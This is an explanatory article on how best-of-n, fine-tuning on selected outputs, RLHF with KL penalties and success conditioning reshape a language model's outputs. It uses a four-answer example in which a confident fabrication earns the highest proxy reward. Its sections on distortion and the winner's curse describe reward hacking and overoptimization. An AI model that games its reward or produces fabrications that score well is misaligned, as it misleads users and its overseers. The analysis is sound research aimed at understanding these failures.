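# How conditioning language models on high reward changes what they write

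## What does it mean to condition a language model on a high score?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible piece of text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Conditioning it on a high score, or a high reward, means shifting what it writes towards text that some scorer would rate well. The scorer may be a person, an automatic test or a second model that imitates human ratings. Developers have four main ways of doing this. They can put the desired score into the prompt, generate several answers and keep the best, train the model further on answers that passed a filter, or use reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earned reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) attributes the success of ChatGPT to reinforcement learning on human ratings, which remains one part of how companies prepare models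 for use.

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities assigned to each of its tokens in turn. Developers train the model by adjusting its parameters, also called weights, to make a very large body of existing text as probable as possible (Korbak, 2024, *Aligning language models with human preferences*).

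A prompt conditions a language model's distribution over text in the ordinary sense of probability theory. It fixes the opening, and the model draws the rest from the probabilities given that opening. Lambert gives the example "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model trained only to continue text, supplied George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had been through RLHF and other further training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models named the right president but went on to write different kinds of document.

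Prompting alone can do a good deal of steering, but Korbak points out that finding the right opening is a hard search with no clear shortcuts. Hence the interest in scores. In what follows, the *base model* is the model as it stands before any selection or reinforcement, and its probabilities over outputs are the *base distribution*. (Researchers often keep "base model" for one trained on nothing but raw text. The wider sense also covers a starting point that already follows instructions.)

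### The score and the quality it stands for

Designers want *true quality*, meaning answers that are correct, useful, well written, or whatever the task calls for. Nobody can compute that for millions of outputs, so designers compute a *proxy reward* instead. For a mathematics problem, this can be a check against the known answer. For open-ended writing, it usually comes from a *reward model*, a model trained on human or machine judgements to predict the score an output would get.

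The usual training data for a reward model are comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model gives each response a number, and training adjusts those numbers until the gap between them predicts the choice:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two responses have the same score, each wins half the time. If the first scores 1 point higher, it wins 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, it wins 95% of the time. Only the difference between scores matters here, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

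These predictions are rough. The reward model in *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) agreed with the human choice in 75.48% of held-out comparisons, compared with 68% for an alternative they considered. Some of the mismatches presumably occur because people disagree with one another. But annotators can also measure the wrong thing. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an earlier project in which hired labelers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. In the 2020 project, the researchers worked more closely with labelers, giving them detailed instructions and regular feedback, which narrows such a gap but may not close it. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

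Since true quality can't be measured directly, experiments on this subject often use a substitute for it too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a reward model with 70 billion parameters, whose scores are called the "gold" reward. This model labels pairs of answers, and much smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, learn proxy rewards from those labels. The researchers can then measure exactly how much the proxy and gold rewards differ, but this doesn't test whether the gold reward tracks what people value.

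A small example makes the gap easier to follow. Suppose a prompt has only four possible answers.

| Answer | Base probability | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.08 | 2 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.02 | 3 | 0.1 |

From A to C, better answers get higher proxy rewards. D is a confident fabrication, but it scores higher than C. If these rewards came from a reward model of the kind just described, it would predict that annotators choose D over C 73% of the time. The base model writes D only once in fifty answers, and its average proxy reward (0.52) is close to its average true quality (0.49).

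### Score conditioning

Conditioning a model on a score comes from research on programs that play games and control simulated robots. In much of reinforcement learning, the program learns to predict how much reward each action will bring. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed making the reward an input instead. The program receives a command to obtain a given amount of reward within a given time, and it learns from records of past behaviour which actions go with which commands.

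Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) built a working version in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent learns the conditional probability of each action, which is how often that action came first among all recorded stretches of play that began in a given state, lasted a given number of steps and earned a given total. In a toy world with four states, these frequencies can be counted directly. One action there earns 2 points in a single step and another earns 1, so a command for 2 points selects the first action and a command for 1 selects the second. In larger worlds, the exact combination of state, length and total may never have come up, so a neural network estimates the missing probabilities.

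Their procedure also improves with practice. It stores the best episodes so far, trains on them, and then draws new commands from a range that starts at the average return of the top episodes and ends one standard deviation above it. It never formally maximises reward, but repeatedly commands a slightly higher return and records the result. The finished agent may not reliably obey a command for a low return, because the poor episodes have dropped out of its training data.

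*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to the architecture behind GPT models. It represents each recorded episode as a repeating sequence of return-to-go (the sum of rewards still to come), state, and action. The network is trained to predict each action from what comes before it in the sequence. When the network is used, an operator enters a desired return in place of a recorded one. After the network produces an action, the environment supplies a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts that reward from the target before the next step. If the target is 10 and the first action earns 3, the network receives a target of 7 for its second action.

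The researchers illustrate this with a route-finding problem in which a traveller loses one point for every step until reaching the goal. The training data consist of random walks, with no expert routes among them. When the researchers steered the network towards the highest possible return at each node, it produced the shortest path. The data already contained good steps mixed with bad ones, and the score label let the network pick out the good ones.

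Conditioning on a high score looks a lot like filtering the data for high scores. To test how similar they are, Chen and colleagues compared the decision transformer with plain imitators trained on only the best-scoring share of the data. On one dataset from a simulated running robot, with scores scaled so that 100 is expert level, an imitator trained on all the data scored 4.3, one trained on the top tenth scored 40.8, and the decision transformer scored 36.6. In most environments, the decision transformer came close to the best filtered imitator, although it had trained on the whole dataset and had not been given a cutoff.

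The method is simpler for text, because a whole answer usually gets one score. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) describes Quark, a 2022 method in which a reward model sorts a language model's completions into quantiles. Each quantile gets its own special token, and the language model trains on the completions conditioned on their tokens. A developer then prompts the model with the top quantile's token. Korbak used such labels during the original training on internet text, and found that a model trained this way was better aligned and more robust to attack than models trained with the other objectives he tried.

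The scorer rates stored text, and supervised training on that text changes the model's weights. When the model is used, it writes a single answer, which doesn't need to be scored. In the four-answer example, requesting a score of 2 should produce C, and requesting a 3 should produce D.

### Best-of-n

The simplest method, also known as rejection sampling or reranking, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The program draws *n* answers from the base model, a reward model scores each one, and the user sees the answer with the highest score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 4 to 64 as the typical range for *n*. Because the weights don't change, the sampling has to be repeated for every use, and at *n* = 64 the model generates 64 answers for each one the user sees.

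In *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions using a web browser, evaluators preferred the best of 64 answers to the same model's ordinary answer 68% of the time. Adding reinforcement learning brought little further benefit, possibly because both methods optimised the same reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats best-of-n and reinforcement learning as the two typical ways to optimise a reward model's score, and much of the quantitative evidence on what goes wrong compares the two.

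In the example, best-of-n can return D only if D is among the samples. This is rare with two samples but close to certain with two hundred, and best-of-n then selects D.

### Fine-tuning on selected outputs

A developer who does not want to generate *n* samples on every use can do the sampling during training instead. The model generates many outputs, a scorer picks the good ones, and the model trains to imitate those. *RAFT* is a clear example. For each prompt in a batch, the current model writes K responses, the reward model ranks them, and the top response goes into a training set. The model is fine-tuned on that set, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. In effect, Dong and colleagues train the model to write in one attempt what best-of-K would have selected. *BrowserAgent* (2025), a paper on web agents, describes the approach as widely adopted.

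The score can come from a simple check of the final answer instead of a reward model. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, write out its reasoning before answering, then fine-tuned it on the reasoning that ended in the correct answer. This amounts to a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They repeated the process, each time generating new data with the latest model but fine-tuning the original one to avoid overfitting. The resulting model scored 72.5% on a test of commonsense questions, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times as large.

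*STaR* selects reasoning by checking only the final answer, on the stated assumption that reasoning that leads to the right answer is better, so a bad argument passes if it ends in a lucky guess. For problems the model kept failing, the researchers gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led there, then deleted the hint and trained on the result as though the model had solved the problem without it. This helped on hard problems, but it also means that part of the training set consists of justifications written to fit an answer the model had already been given.

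OpenAI used a method of this family, called FeedME, for its commercial model text-davinci-002. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that the model was trained on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. It was not trained with reinforcement learning, though many outside observers, including the post's author, had for months blamed reinforcement learning for its oddities. Its successor, text-davinci-003, did use reinforcement learning, as Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* also notes. Another comment quotes Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, as saying that the top-rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. Text-davinci-002 was therefore trained partly to imitate the best outputs of other models.

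### RLHF with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, also changes the weights, but it learns from bad outputs as well as good ones. Lambert describes three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, train a reward model on human preferences, then optimise the language model against that reward model. In the third step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, after which the cycle repeats. OpenAI's customer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, describes the same loop with a "grader" in place of the reward model. When a program can check the result, Lambert calls the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

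If this loop maximizes reward alone, the best possible model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. Korbak stresses that this is a different problem from a faulty reward, because even with a perfect scorer the optimal model would repeat one excellent answer forever. In practice, researchers have seen a less extreme version, in which models write repetitive and less fluent text, in tasks from translation to code generation.

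The standard remedy is to penalize the model for moving away from the base model, as measured by *KL divergence*. This is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output is than under the base model. A model that always wrote D would have made it fifty times more likely, for a divergence of log 50, or about 3.9. RLHF subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reward, and a larger multiple means that the same departure takes more extra reward to justify. The base model and the reward model both stay frozen during this stage. Dong and colleagues note that, because the divergence is measured in this direction, the penalty also keeps the trained model from writing any response that the base model could never have written.

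RLHF is difficult to run. Its common algorithm, PPO, keeps four models in memory at once. In 2023 experiments by Mukobi and colleagues on models of about 7 billion parameters, 37% of RLHF runs in a sweep of settings broke down with exploding losses. The alternative they propose filters the model's outputs as *RAFT* does and adds a KL penalty, so these methods overlap.

### Distortion

In the four-answer example, the designers want probability to move from A and B to C. We call any change in content beyond this intended improvement a *distortion*. Distortion takes four forms.

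When conditioning shifts probability to D, it selects for the scorer's errors. *Reward hacking* means getting a high proxy reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Overoptimization* means applying so much pressure that the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

Conditioning on a high score can reduce variety even when the scorer is accurate. A model that always answers C achieves the highest true quality available. That is fine if the prompt asks for a capital city, but if it asks for a bedtime story, every user gets the same story.

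A high score in the prompt can also change the model's inference about who is writing, though this is harder to see in a table of four answers. The model continues a score as it does any other text, with whatever usually appears alongside it. Suppose the highly rated answers in its training data came mostly from self-assured specialists. A request for a high rating may then lead the model to adopt a specialist's tone and mention long experience, even on a question where it has no matching knowledge.

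A model's outputs create feedback when they affect later training data or the events the text is about. *RAFT* does this by design, because it uses each round's highest-scoring outputs to train the model that writes the next round's candidates. FeedME had a longer loop, in which labelers rated samples from earlier OpenAI models and the top-rated samples were used to train text-davinci-002. A mannerism in one of those samples could be passed on along with whatever had earned it the top rating of 7.

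## How do selection and reinforcement change what a model is likely to write?

Best-of-n, fine-tuning on selected outputs and RLHF all reweight the base distribution. Each method multiplies an answer's base probability by a weight that depends on its score, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The methods differ in the weight they apply, which can be derived exactly in a short calculation for an idealised version of each.

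### The optimum of RLHF

RLHF with a KL penalty looks for the distribution π over answers that maximises

J(π) = (average of r(x) under π) − β · KL(π, π₀)

Here x is an answer, r(x) is its proxy reward, π₀ is the base distribution and β sets the size of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the maximum lies at

π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

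where Z is the sum of π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all answers. This operation is *exponential tilting*.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a compact proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r(x) = β log π\*(x) − β log π₀(x) + β log Z. When we substitute this into J, the terms in π₀ cancel against those in the KL penalty, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π, π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J reaches its maximum only at π = π\*.

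In the four-answer example, A to D have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. With β = 1, their weights are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.09. Multiplying these by the base probabilities gives 0.600, 0.815, 0.591 and 0.402, which sum to 2.41. Dividing each by that sum gives new probabilities of about 0.25, 0.34, 0.25 and 0.17. The average proxy reward rises from 0.52 to 1.33. D, the fabrication, is still the least likely answer, but the model writes it about eight times as often as before.

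D has the highest reward, but the optimal model doesn't always write it, because the penalty grows as D becomes more likely. Korbak and colleagues write the objective as an average of net rewards, where an answer's net reward is r(x) minus β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its base-model probability. At the optimum, all four answers have the same net reward, 0.88, so moving probability from one to another gains nothing. A model that always wrote D would get a reward of 3 and a penalty of 3.91, which is worse than leaving the base model unchanged.

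Lowering β from 2 to 0.5 raises D's probability from 6% to 53% and reduces average true quality to 0.41, below the base model's 0.49. As β approaches zero, D's probability approaches 100%.

### Tilting as a Bayesian update

Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing evidence is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Exponential tilting has the same form. The base model is the prior and exp(r(x)/β) is the likelihood, so the scaled reward r(x)/β is the log-likelihood.

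Korbak and colleagues take the evidence to be a yes-or-no variable for whether the model's output is optimal, and stipulate that the probability of a yes, given answer x, is exp(r(x)) when β is 1. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so every reward must be zero or less. We can ensure this by subtracting a constant from every reward, which changes Z but not π\*. If we subtract 3 from each reward in the example, the probabilities of a yes become 5% for A, 14% for B, 37% for C and 100% for D. If an examiner approved drafts at those rates, and the base model kept writing until one was approved, the approved drafts would follow the tilted distribution exactly. The examiner would approve about 12% of what the model wrote.

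In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. The tilted model then writes what the base model would write, given that the text is inoffensive.

If the reward comes from a reward model trained on comparisons, exp(r₁ − r₂) is the predicted odds that an annotator prefers the first answer to the second. Tilting with β = 1 multiplies the base odds between any two answers by those preference odds. The base model writes D a quarter as often as C, and the predicted preference odds favour D by 2.7 to 1, so the tilted model writes D about two-thirds as often as C.

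A larger β makes the same reward count as weaker evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strongly penalised update as modest, in contrast to one that treats the observation as absolute truth.

On the Bayesian reading, an RLHF model can stay fluent and varied because it keeps the base model as its prior. But this doesn't show that the update is a sound inference about quality. Bayes' rule gives good conclusions only from a good likelihood, and here the likelihood is whatever the scorer outputs. The examiner in the example supplies a bad one, since it approves every fabrication. Korbak and colleagues make a related distinction between choosing a target distribution that doesn't capture what people want and failing to approximate the chosen target.

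### Conditioning on a threshold

With a pass mark, the likelihood is 1 for answers that pass and 0 for those that fail. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Every text containing a curse gets probability zero, and all other texts keep their relative probabilities.

Suppose an output in the example needs a score of at least 2 to pass. The probabilities of A and B fall to 0. C and D had base probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, and dividing each by their total of 0.10 gives 0.8 and 0.2. Fine-tuning on selected outputs trains the model toward this distribution when the filter keeps every output that passes.

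The filter reduces the probability of low-scoring answers more than tilting does, but it doesn't change the relative probabilities of the answers that pass. C remains four times as likely as D, as it was in the base model, whereas tilting with β = 1 makes C only about one and a half times as likely as D. The filter also moves the model much further from the base model overall, with a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.30, compared with 0.45 for the tilt.

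### Best-of-n

Best-of-n returns answer x if none of the n samples scores higher than x and at least one of them is x. Let F(x) be the probability that a single draw from the base model scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers have the same score, then

P(best of n is x) = F(x)ⁿ − F⁻(x)ⁿ

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive this formula in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. In the example, best-of-n selects A only if all four samples are A, which has probability 0.6⁴ = 0.13. For B, the formula gives 0.9⁴ − 0.6⁴ = 0.53. The table compares the result with the other distributions, rounded to two decimals.

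| | Base | Tilt, β = 1 | Score of at least 2 | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Average proxy reward | 0.52 | 1.33 | 2.20 | 1.29 |
| KL from base | 0 | 0.45 | 2.30 | 0.52 |

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. If D scored 30 instead of 3, the best-of-4 column would stay the same, while the tilted model would write almost nothing but D. Best-of-n is therefore less affected by a scorer that occasionally gives absurdly high numbers, though with enough samples it still selects whatever the scorer ranks first.

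Researchers often want to know how far best-of-n moves the model, so that they can compare it with RLHF at the same distance. The usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

We can calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base distribution by replacing each score with its percentile u in the base distribution, a number between 0 and 1. The highest of n percentiles has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, while a single draw has density 1. The KL divergence is therefore the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over best-of-n samples, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

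This argument treats the percentile as continuous, so it is exact only if no single answer has nonzero probability and no two answers tie. Several papers had treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound on the divergence when the set of answers is finite. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

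They also show that if no answer has a base probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. This error is usually tiny for long texts: with 64 samples and δ at one in a million, it is at most 0.008. It can matter for short answers. In the four-answer example, the formula gives 0.64 for n = 4, but the true value is 0.52. For n = 200, it gives 4.30, but the true value is 3.80, close to the ceiling of 3.91 for a model that always writes D.

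Another result in the same paper is that the best of n samples can beat one ordinary sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time if the reward itself is the judge. This is because the ordinary sample is as likely as any of the other n to have the highest reward. For n = 64, the limit is 98.5%, but human evaluators in *WebGPT* preferred the best of 64 only 68% of the time. Much of the difference presumably reflects disagreement between the evaluators and the reward model.

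Best-of-n is closely related to tilting, because its weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ equals n·exp((n − 1) log u), an exponential tilt with the logarithm of the percentile as reward and β = 1/(n − 1). Drawing more samples therefore has the same effect as using a smaller penalty. Best-of-n optimises a function of rank, and win rates also depend on rank. This may help explain why, in experiments cited by Beirami and colleagues, best-of-n achieved a higher win rate than KL-penalised reinforcement learning at the same divergence.

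### Success conditioning as a policy improvement

*Success conditioning* means imitating the choices made in attempts that succeeded. *STaR* and a decision transformer prompted for success are both examples. These methods don't explicitly maximise anything, and it was unclear what problem they solved until Russo (2026) gave an exact answer in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*.

A policy is a rule for choosing the next action in each state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Bayes' rule gives the success-conditioned policy:

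new probability of a token = old probability × (chance of success after the token) / (chance of success before it)

Suppose a model is partway through a proof and has a 20% chance of finishing correctly. Conditioning on success makes a token that raises the chance to 30% one and a half times as likely, and a token that lowers it to 10% half as likely. When we multiply these ratios along a whole answer, the intermediate chances of success cancel. The product is 1 divided by the initial success rate for answers that succeed, and 0 for answers that fail. Token-by-token imitation of successes therefore gives the same distribution over whole answers as the filter. This relies on text being deterministic, meaning that choosing a token only appends it. The equivalence can fail in a game with dice, because an imitator can copy a winner's moves but not the winner's rolls.

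Russo's theorem places this update among trust-region methods, the family that includes PPO. Such methods estimate how much a change would help from data collected under the current policy. The estimate becomes unreliable as the policy moves away from that data, so they look for the largest estimated improvement within a fixed distance. Success conditioning turns out to solve a problem of this kind exactly. It measures distance by the *chi-squared divergence*, which is the average, over the old policy's choices, of

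(new probability / old probability − 1)²

The sum over states weights each state by how often successful attempts visit it. The size of the region is not chosen by anyone, because it equals a quantity that Russo calls *action-influence*, which measures how much the chance of success varies with the action chosen. At each state, action-influence is the variance of the success chances across actions, divided by the square of their average.

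At every state, three quantities are equal: the relative improvement in the chance of success from switching to the new policy for one step, the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the old, and the action-influence. By the formula above, the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, minus 1, equals the action's advantage, which is how far its chance of success is above average, as a fraction of that average. The chi-squared divergence and the action-influence are therefore both the average squared advantage under the old policy. The improvement is the average advantage under the new policy, which reduces to the same value because the old policy's average advantage is zero.

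In the four-answer example, we can treat each whole answer as one action and a score of at least 2 as success. All three quantities are then 9:

- **Relative improvement:** the success rate rises from 0.1 to 1, a gain of nine times the original rate.
- **Policy change:** A and B, with 0.9 of the base probability, each contribute (0 − 1)² = 1, while C and D, with 0.1, each contribute (10 − 1)² = 81. The average is 0.9 + 8.1 = 9.
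- **Action-influence:** success has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.09, and 0.09/0.01 = 9.

The theorem guarantees that exact success conditioning never makes the policy worse at passing the filter. Improvement here means a higher pass rate, so a fabrication that passes counts as much as any other passing output.

Success conditioning may barely improve a policy, however. Russo considers a choice between two slot-machine arms, which pay out with probability 0.495 and 0.505. The current policy pulls each half the time. The first arm produces 49.5% of its successes and the second 50.5%, so the new policy pulls the arms in those proportions. The success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, which closes 1% of the gap to always pulling the better arm. The action-influence is 0.0001. Enough data would easily identify the better arm, but the new policy would still pull it only 50.5% of the time. Exponential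 tilting can favor the better arm more strongly, because a developer can choose β. With each arm's success rate as its reward and β = 0.01, the tilted policy pulls the better arm 73% of the time.

Russo describes success conditioning as conservative, partly because chi-squared divergence penalises increases in rare actions more heavily than KL divergence does. For an action with an old probability of one in a million, a chi-squared limit of 1 lets the probability rise to 0.1%, while a KL limit of 1 lets it rise to about 9.5%. But success conditioning sets its own limit, which can be very large. If each answer either passes or fails, the limit is (1 − p)/p, where p is the base pass rate. Requiring a score of 3 in the example raises the limit to 49, and the model then writes only D. The update is conservative relative to the improvement it makes, but it can still change the model drastically.

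The equality lets a developer check for improvement without generating and scoring new outputs. The developer can compare the old and new policies' token probabilities on successful attempts that are already labelled. If those probabilities have hardly changed, the update has probably achieved little.

### The link to policy gradients

REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, estimates the direction in which small changes to the weights raise average reward fastest. When rewards are 0 or 1, this direction is the average, over all outputs, of the reward times the gradient of the output's log-probability. Failures have zero reward, so they add nothing to the sum. Training a model to imitate successful outputs follows the average gradient of log-probability over those outputs only. Both averages add up the same gradients, but REINFORCE divides by the number of all outputs and imitation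 divides by the number of successes, so the imitation step equals the REINFORCE step divided by the success rate. Russo proves that this holds exactly when the successful outputs come from the current model.

One step of fine-tuning a model on successful outputs it has just sampled is therefore a step of reinforcement learning. It goes in the same direction as a REINFORCE step with the same learning rate, but at a success rate of 1% it is a hundred times larger. From the second step on, REINFORCE samples new outputs from the updated model, while ordinary fine-tuning keeps training on the old batch and so keeps moving towards the old model conditioned on success.

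Imitation and reinforcement learning can overlap. *STaR* and a simple policy-gradient method can start with the same update and then differ mainly in how often they collect new data. RLHF systems also differ in other ways, such as using graded rewards and KL penalties.

### Several goals and repeated rounds

An earlier result seems to contradict Russo's guarantee. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) studied agents that pursue several goals. These agents label each attempt with the outcome it reached, then learn to imitate that attempt when given that outcome as a goal. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this training can make a policy worse, and that repeating it can make the policy worse still.

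Relabelling can make an agent worse because it pools attempts made under different commands. Suppose there are two goals and two actions, and each action reaches its own goal 70% of the time and the other goal 30% of the time. An agent that already picks the right action for each command succeeds 70% of the time. The two actions are equally common in the pool, so among attempts that reached the first goal, 70% used the right action and 30% used the wrong one and succeeded by luck. The retrained agent copies that mixture, and its success rate falls to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. In the paper's own example, the loss is about 13%.

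The two results are consistent because they compare the new policy with different baselines. According to both papers, conditioning on success improves on the policy that generated the pooled data. Eysenbach and colleagues compare the new policy with the separate policies the agent had before pooling, which may have been better. With a single goal there is no pooling, and they note that repeated exact updates reach the best policy.

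An agent in a navigation task was commanded to reach one goal nine times as often as the other, and it failed to learn a near-optimal route to the rarer goal. Dividing out the pooled policy fixed the problem. The same correction raised the median result by only 3% on a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, but the gain was 149% when the researchers skewed the actions in the data and 62% when they skewed the goals. The risk of this problem in language models probably depends on how their outputs are labeled. Fine-tuning on correct answers keeps each answer attached to its original question, so it doesn't pool different tasks. A system that commands many different scores and relabels each output with the score it earned is closer to the case in the paper.

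Russo left open what happens when success conditioning runs repeatedly. In *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, Brun and Sun (2026) proved that, for a broad class of decision problems, repeated success conditioning converges to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy already takes. An analysis from 2022 had reached a similar conclusion for an equivalent algorithm under somewhat different assumptions. Brun and Sun add explicit bounds on the number of rounds.

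Convergence can be slow. With a single decision, k rounds multiply each action's initial probability by its success rate to the power k, so the number of rounds plays the same role as 1/β in a tilt. In Russo's two-armed example, the policy needs about 230 rounds before it pulls the better arm 99% of the time. For problems with many steps, the proven limit grows as a power of the desired accuracy, and the exponent may be arbitrarily large. These are worst-case limits, and Brun and Sun expect that typical problems may converge faster.

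Repeating a flawed filter doesn't correct it. With a pass mark of 2 in the four-answer example, one exact round brings the pass rate to 100%, so every later round leaves C at 0.8 and D at 0.2.

### Where real training departs from the formulas

All these results describe exact updates, which a trained network only approximates. For text, Russo shows that when a model imitates successes imperfectly, its success rate differs from the ideal by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is its excess imitation loss over a whole answer. An excess of 0.02 allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points. But an excess of only 0.001 per token adds up to 1 over a thousand tokens, which gives a nearly useless bound of 71 points.

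The formulas also treat each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same weights for all of them. A weight change that raises reward on one prompt can therefore alter answers to others in ways these distributions don't describe.

When a network can't match the tilted target, the direction of the divergence matters. RLHF minimises KL(π, π\*), an average over the trained model's own outputs. This penalises writing what the target makes rare, but only lightly penalises leaving out what the target makes common. In the example, a model that wrote only B would have a divergence of just 1.08 from the tilted target. Supervised training averages over the training data instead, so the same omission would give an infinite loss. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes models' tendency to concentrate on a single solution to RLHF's light penalty for omissions, and describes the tendency as still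 pervasive in reinforcement learning.

Some training runs optimize for something other than the tilted target. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that output diversity keeps falling without a KL penalty, and that adding one preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, has a KL penalty, but it rescales rewards within each group of sampled answers by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A group with rewards 0, 0, 0 and 1 therefore produces the same training signal as one with 0, 0, 0 and 100. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the policies GRPO converges to differ fundamentally from those produced by exponential tilting.

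Developers may also stop a run before it reaches any optimum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, an explicit KL penalty often makes little practical difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a given distance. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain a pattern from earlier RLHF runs, in which average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Tilting produces this pattern if base rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, since the gain in reward is then σ√(2·KL). However, that formula describes the optima for different values of β, while the experiments followed single runs in progress.

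Finally, training can reinforce only the answers it samples. If the example had a fifth answer with a base probability of one in a million and a reward of 20, the tilting formula with β = 1 would give it more than 99% of the probability. But a developer who drew 10,000 answers from the base model would have only about a 1% chance of seeing it. Training would therefore probably miss this answer, which is a loss if it is a brilliant solution but a benefit if it is nonsense that the reward model scores too highly.

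## Why can a higher score go with a worse answer?

A proxy reward combines true quality with error, and selecting for a high score favours both. If a reward model scores a hundred answers, the top one is probably better than average, but its score is also the most likely to be too high. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. Bidders at an auction each estimate what an item is worth, and the highest estimate tends to be too high, so the winner overpays. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the auction to explain best-of-n. Each extra sample acts like another bidder and raises the chance that the winning score is badly wrong.

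### The winner's curse with normal errors

Suppose that true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scorer adds an independent error with the same distribution. The errors average zero, so the scorer looks unbiased. Now consider an answer with a score of 4. It could have a quality of 4 and no error, but a quality of 2 with an error of 2 is about 55 times as likely, because two moderately unusual values are much more common than one extreme value. Quality and error have identical distributions here, so on average each supplies half of the score. *Half of an exceptional score is error.*

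*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI, gives the general formula for normal quality and normal error:

expected quality = mean quality + (score − mean score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the standard deviation of the error is half that of quality, 80% of an exceptional score reflects quality on average. If the two standard deviations are equal, the highest-scoring of 100 samples has an average score of about 3.5 and an average quality of about 1.8. Selecting with a perfect scorer would have given an average quality of about 2.5.

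The selected answer is therefore worse than its score suggests, but still much better than an ordinary one. In this model, more selection always helps, so the winner's curse with normal errors can explain why answers fall short of their scores, but not why more selection would make them worse.

A scorer can in principle correct for its own error. In one of their proofs, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy equal to the expected true quality given all the comparison data. Any rule that picks an answer from those data then has an average proxy reward equal to its average true quality, so the winner's curse disappears. In the normal example, this correction halves every score, so the ranking and the selected answer stay the same. The correction changes the selection only when some answers' scores are more uncertain than others.

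### How quality comes to fall

In the four-answer example, the highest score belongs to the worst answer. Applying the best-of-n formula gives these results:

| n | Chance of C (best answer) | Chance of D (fabrication) | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.494 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 1.29 | 0.615 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.648 |
| 16 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 2.09 | 0.623 |
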